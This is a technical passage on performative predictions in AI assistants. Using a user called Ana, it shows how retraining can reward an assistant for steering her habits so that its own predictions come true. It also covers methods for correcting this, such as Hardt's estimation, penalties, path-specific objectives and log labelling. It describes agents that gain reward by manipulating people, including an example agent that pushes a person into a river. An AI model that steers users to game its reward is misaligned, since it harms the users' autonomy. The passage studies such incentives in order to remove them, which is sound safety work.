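The established uses of these weights are in recommendation and advertising, such as experiments that randomised the positions of leading advertisements on Bing. Reweighting can correct for which meetings the assistant chose, but like a holdout of moments, it takes Ana's current habits as given, so it cannot correct for how a year of suggestions has changed them.

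### Estimating the feedback from successive retrainings

If a developer has hidden nothing and logged no probabilities, the sequence of retrained models may still contain the answer. Hardt shows that when behaviour follows the linear model, *s* + β*f*, three successive predictions are enough to recover both unknowns. Call them *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃. Each change in the prediction is β times the change before it, so

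β = (*f*₃ − *f*₂) / (*f*₂ − *f*₁) and *s* = *f*₂ − β*f*₁.

The first three predictions for Ana's notes were 0.30, 0.42 and 0.468. They rose by 0.12 and then by 0.048, so β = 0.048 / 0.12 = 0.4 and *s* = 0.42 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.30. The developer has recovered Ana's unassisted rate, *s*, from assisted meetings alone, after two retrainings and without waiting for the predictions to settle.

The arithmetic is exact only if the rates are, and in practice the developer has to estimate them from a limited number of meetings. To estimate β with a standard error of 0.1, the developer would need about 3,400 meetings with each version. Ana would take more than six years to attend that many, so the developer would have to pool data from many users and assume that they share the same β.

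Hardt's method also assumes that showing a prediction of zero has the same effect as showing nothing. The assumption is false for Armstrong and O'Rourke's imaginary companies. A company that would make a profit of 6 if the oracle published no prediction makes only 4.2 if the oracle publicly predicts zero. Hardt's method would return 4.2 as the stable signal, and the developer would mistake it for the company's normal profit.

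Hardt's penalty on large predictions can also counteract the inflation. With the penalty, predictions settle at *s* / (1 + δ − β). The table shows the effect of δ = 0.4 on Ana's two activities.

| Action | Unassisted rate | β | Prediction without penalty | Prediction with δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | 30% | 0.4 | 50% | 0.30 / 1.0 = 30% |
| Clearing email | 40% | 0.1 | 44% | 0.40 / 1.3 = 31% |

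The prediction for email is now higher than the one for notes, as it should be, but by less than one point. The prediction for notes is exactly right because the penalty equals β for that action. The prediction for email is 9 points too low because email needed a penalty of only 0.1. Any penalty above 0.3 would put the two in the right order, but no single penalty makes both predictions correct. A developer who has already estimated β for each action would do better to leave out the penalty and multiply each settled prediction by 1 − β, which gives the correct values of 30% for notes and 40% for email.

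Both methods fail if Ana changes while the developer is collecting the data. Suppose that she takes on more clients before the last round, and her unassisted rate rises from 30% to 35%. The third prediction is then 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.518 instead of 0.468. The formula now gives β = 0.82 and *s* = 0.175, so a 5-point change in her unassisted rate has doubled the estimated feedback and halved the estimate of that rate. These estimates imply that the predictions will settle at 95%, but they will settle at 58%. If the developer sets a penalty of 0.82 to match the mistaken β, the predictions will settle at 25%, which is 10 points below her new unassisted rate.

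Hardt proves that the starting point's effect still fades with retraining when people change, provided the feedback stays weak enough, but notes that the ratio of successive changes no longer measures β alone. The assistant itself can cause the change if its suggestions gradually become habits. A random holdout works much better when people change, because it compares shown and hidden predictions from the same weeks, so Ana's new clients affect both. Hardt's results are mathematical, so they don't show how closely any real assistant's users follow the linear model.

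### Removing the incentive

The methods described so far correct the evidence. A developer can also change the reward so that training is less likely to favour influencing users.

The simplest change is to count only the next few minutes of behaviour. But this discards later evidence, such as whether Ana used the document on Friday, and a 30-day A/B test can still bring back the incentive to make self-confirming predictions.

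Another option is to subtract a penalty from the assistant's score for changing the user's behavior. In the earlier example, the assistant got 17 matches in 30 days by steering Ana towards notes and 12 by adapting to her. Steering also raised her note-writing from 30% of days to 70%, so a penalty of more than 0.125 matches per percentage point of change would make steering score lower than adapting.

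To apply that penalty, the developer has to know how Ana would have changed without the assistant. Measuring change from her starting habits instead would be imprecise, and it would also penalize changes she made on her own. If she began to write more notes, the assistant could avoid the penalty by discouraging her. The penalty is also the same for a habit she is glad to have and one she would resent.

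*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a reward that ignores any benefit gained by changing the person, but doesn't try to keep the person the same. The paper calls something "delicate", such as a person's preferences, if it is easy to manipulate and hard to say what it should be. For Ana's assistant, the delicate part would be her habits.

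1. The developer chooses a default, such as an assistant that stays quiet, and simulates how Ana's habits would develop under it.
2. For each action the assistant might take, the developer simulates the reward while holding her habits to that default course.
3. Training uses this simulated reward.

If Ana's habits stay at their default, steering her by suggesting notes every day matches what she does on 30% of the 30 days, for a total reward of 9. Adapting to her habits still earns 12. Steering loses its advantage because the reward no longer includes the habit it would create.

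Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the approach with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects a reward of 10. An agent with the new objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1, because it evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. An assistant trained this way could use a habit that Ana already has, but would gain nothing by creating one.

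Farquhar and colleagues also tested the approach in the news recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues. Users' interests still drifted, but less than under ordinary training. Accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Even a recommender that chose at random changed users somewhat. The approach protects people only if an assistant with no reason to change them is unlikely to do so by accident, which Farquhar and colleagues concede is hard to prove.

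No experiment can measure the required reward once effects extend beyond one step. The reward depends on what would happen if Ana received the assistant's suggestions but her habits developed as if she hadn't, which can't happen to a real person. The developer therefore has to simulate her habits, and for a real user that simulation would need checking against a long holdout. A simpler approximation is to treat her habits as fixed at their present state, which worked nearly as well in the recommender simulation. All of these results come from a toy world and simulated news readers, so they are evidence only that the mathematics works when the simulator is accurate.

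Scoring only hidden predictions removes the reward for suggestions that influence the user immediately, which protecting her habits does not do. A developer worried about both immediate influence and changes to her habits would need both methods.

### Keeping assisted actions out of the evidence

When an assistant carries out its own predictions, the developer can at least label each event in the log to show whether the person acted alone, the person acted after being shown a prediction, or the assistant acted. These labels matter for systems such as the one in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), which builds a description of a person from their computer activity and has an assistant, Gumbo, that carries out suggestions on the person's behalf.

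Suppose the assistant writes the notes after 50 of Ana's 100 meetings, chosen at random, and she writes them after 15 of the other 50. The log then has notes for 65% of her meetings. If it also labels the meetings the assistant handled, the developer can exclude those and find the correct rate at which Ana writes notes herself, 30%.

Actions are easy to label when software performs them, because the software can record that it did. Prompted actions are harder, because nobody can tell which of Ana's write-ups the open document caused. Removing every prompted write-up makes Ana seem less likely to write notes unprompted than she is. Suppose the assistant opens the document after 50 random meetings and Ana writes up 25 of those, along with 15 of the 50 where it doesn't open it. Deleting only the 25 prompted write-ups leaves 15 write-ups in 75 meetings, or 20%. The developer has to remove all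 50 meetings where the assistant opened the document, whether or not Ana wrote notes, which leaves 15 write-ups in 50 meetings, the correct 30%.

Removing whole meetings works here because the assistant chose them at random. If it always handled the client meetings and left the internal ones to Ana, only internal meetings would remain, and the data would suggest that she writes notes after 10% of all meetings. Labels show which data to exclude, but the developer still needs random hiding or logged probabilities to make the rest representative.

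Labels could also help with a memory like the one Shaikh and colleagues gave LongNAP. For each stored piece of reasoning, a developer could record whether the assistant had shown a prediction before the activity described, and which earlier memories the model had retrieved when writing it. A dozen entries that all go back to one guess about Ana would then count as one. If Ana deleted a note about her habits, the assistant could also set aside the meetings where it had acted on that note, so that it wouldn't derive the same note again from its own behaviour.

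No label can directly capture a suggestion's delayed influence, as when Ana closes the document but starts writing ten minutes later or the next morning. The developer can exclude everything she does for some period after each suggestion, but a short period lets prompted actions back into the data and a long one leaves almost no data. To choose the period, the developer has to measure how long the effect of a suggestion lasts, which again requires hiding some suggestions at random.
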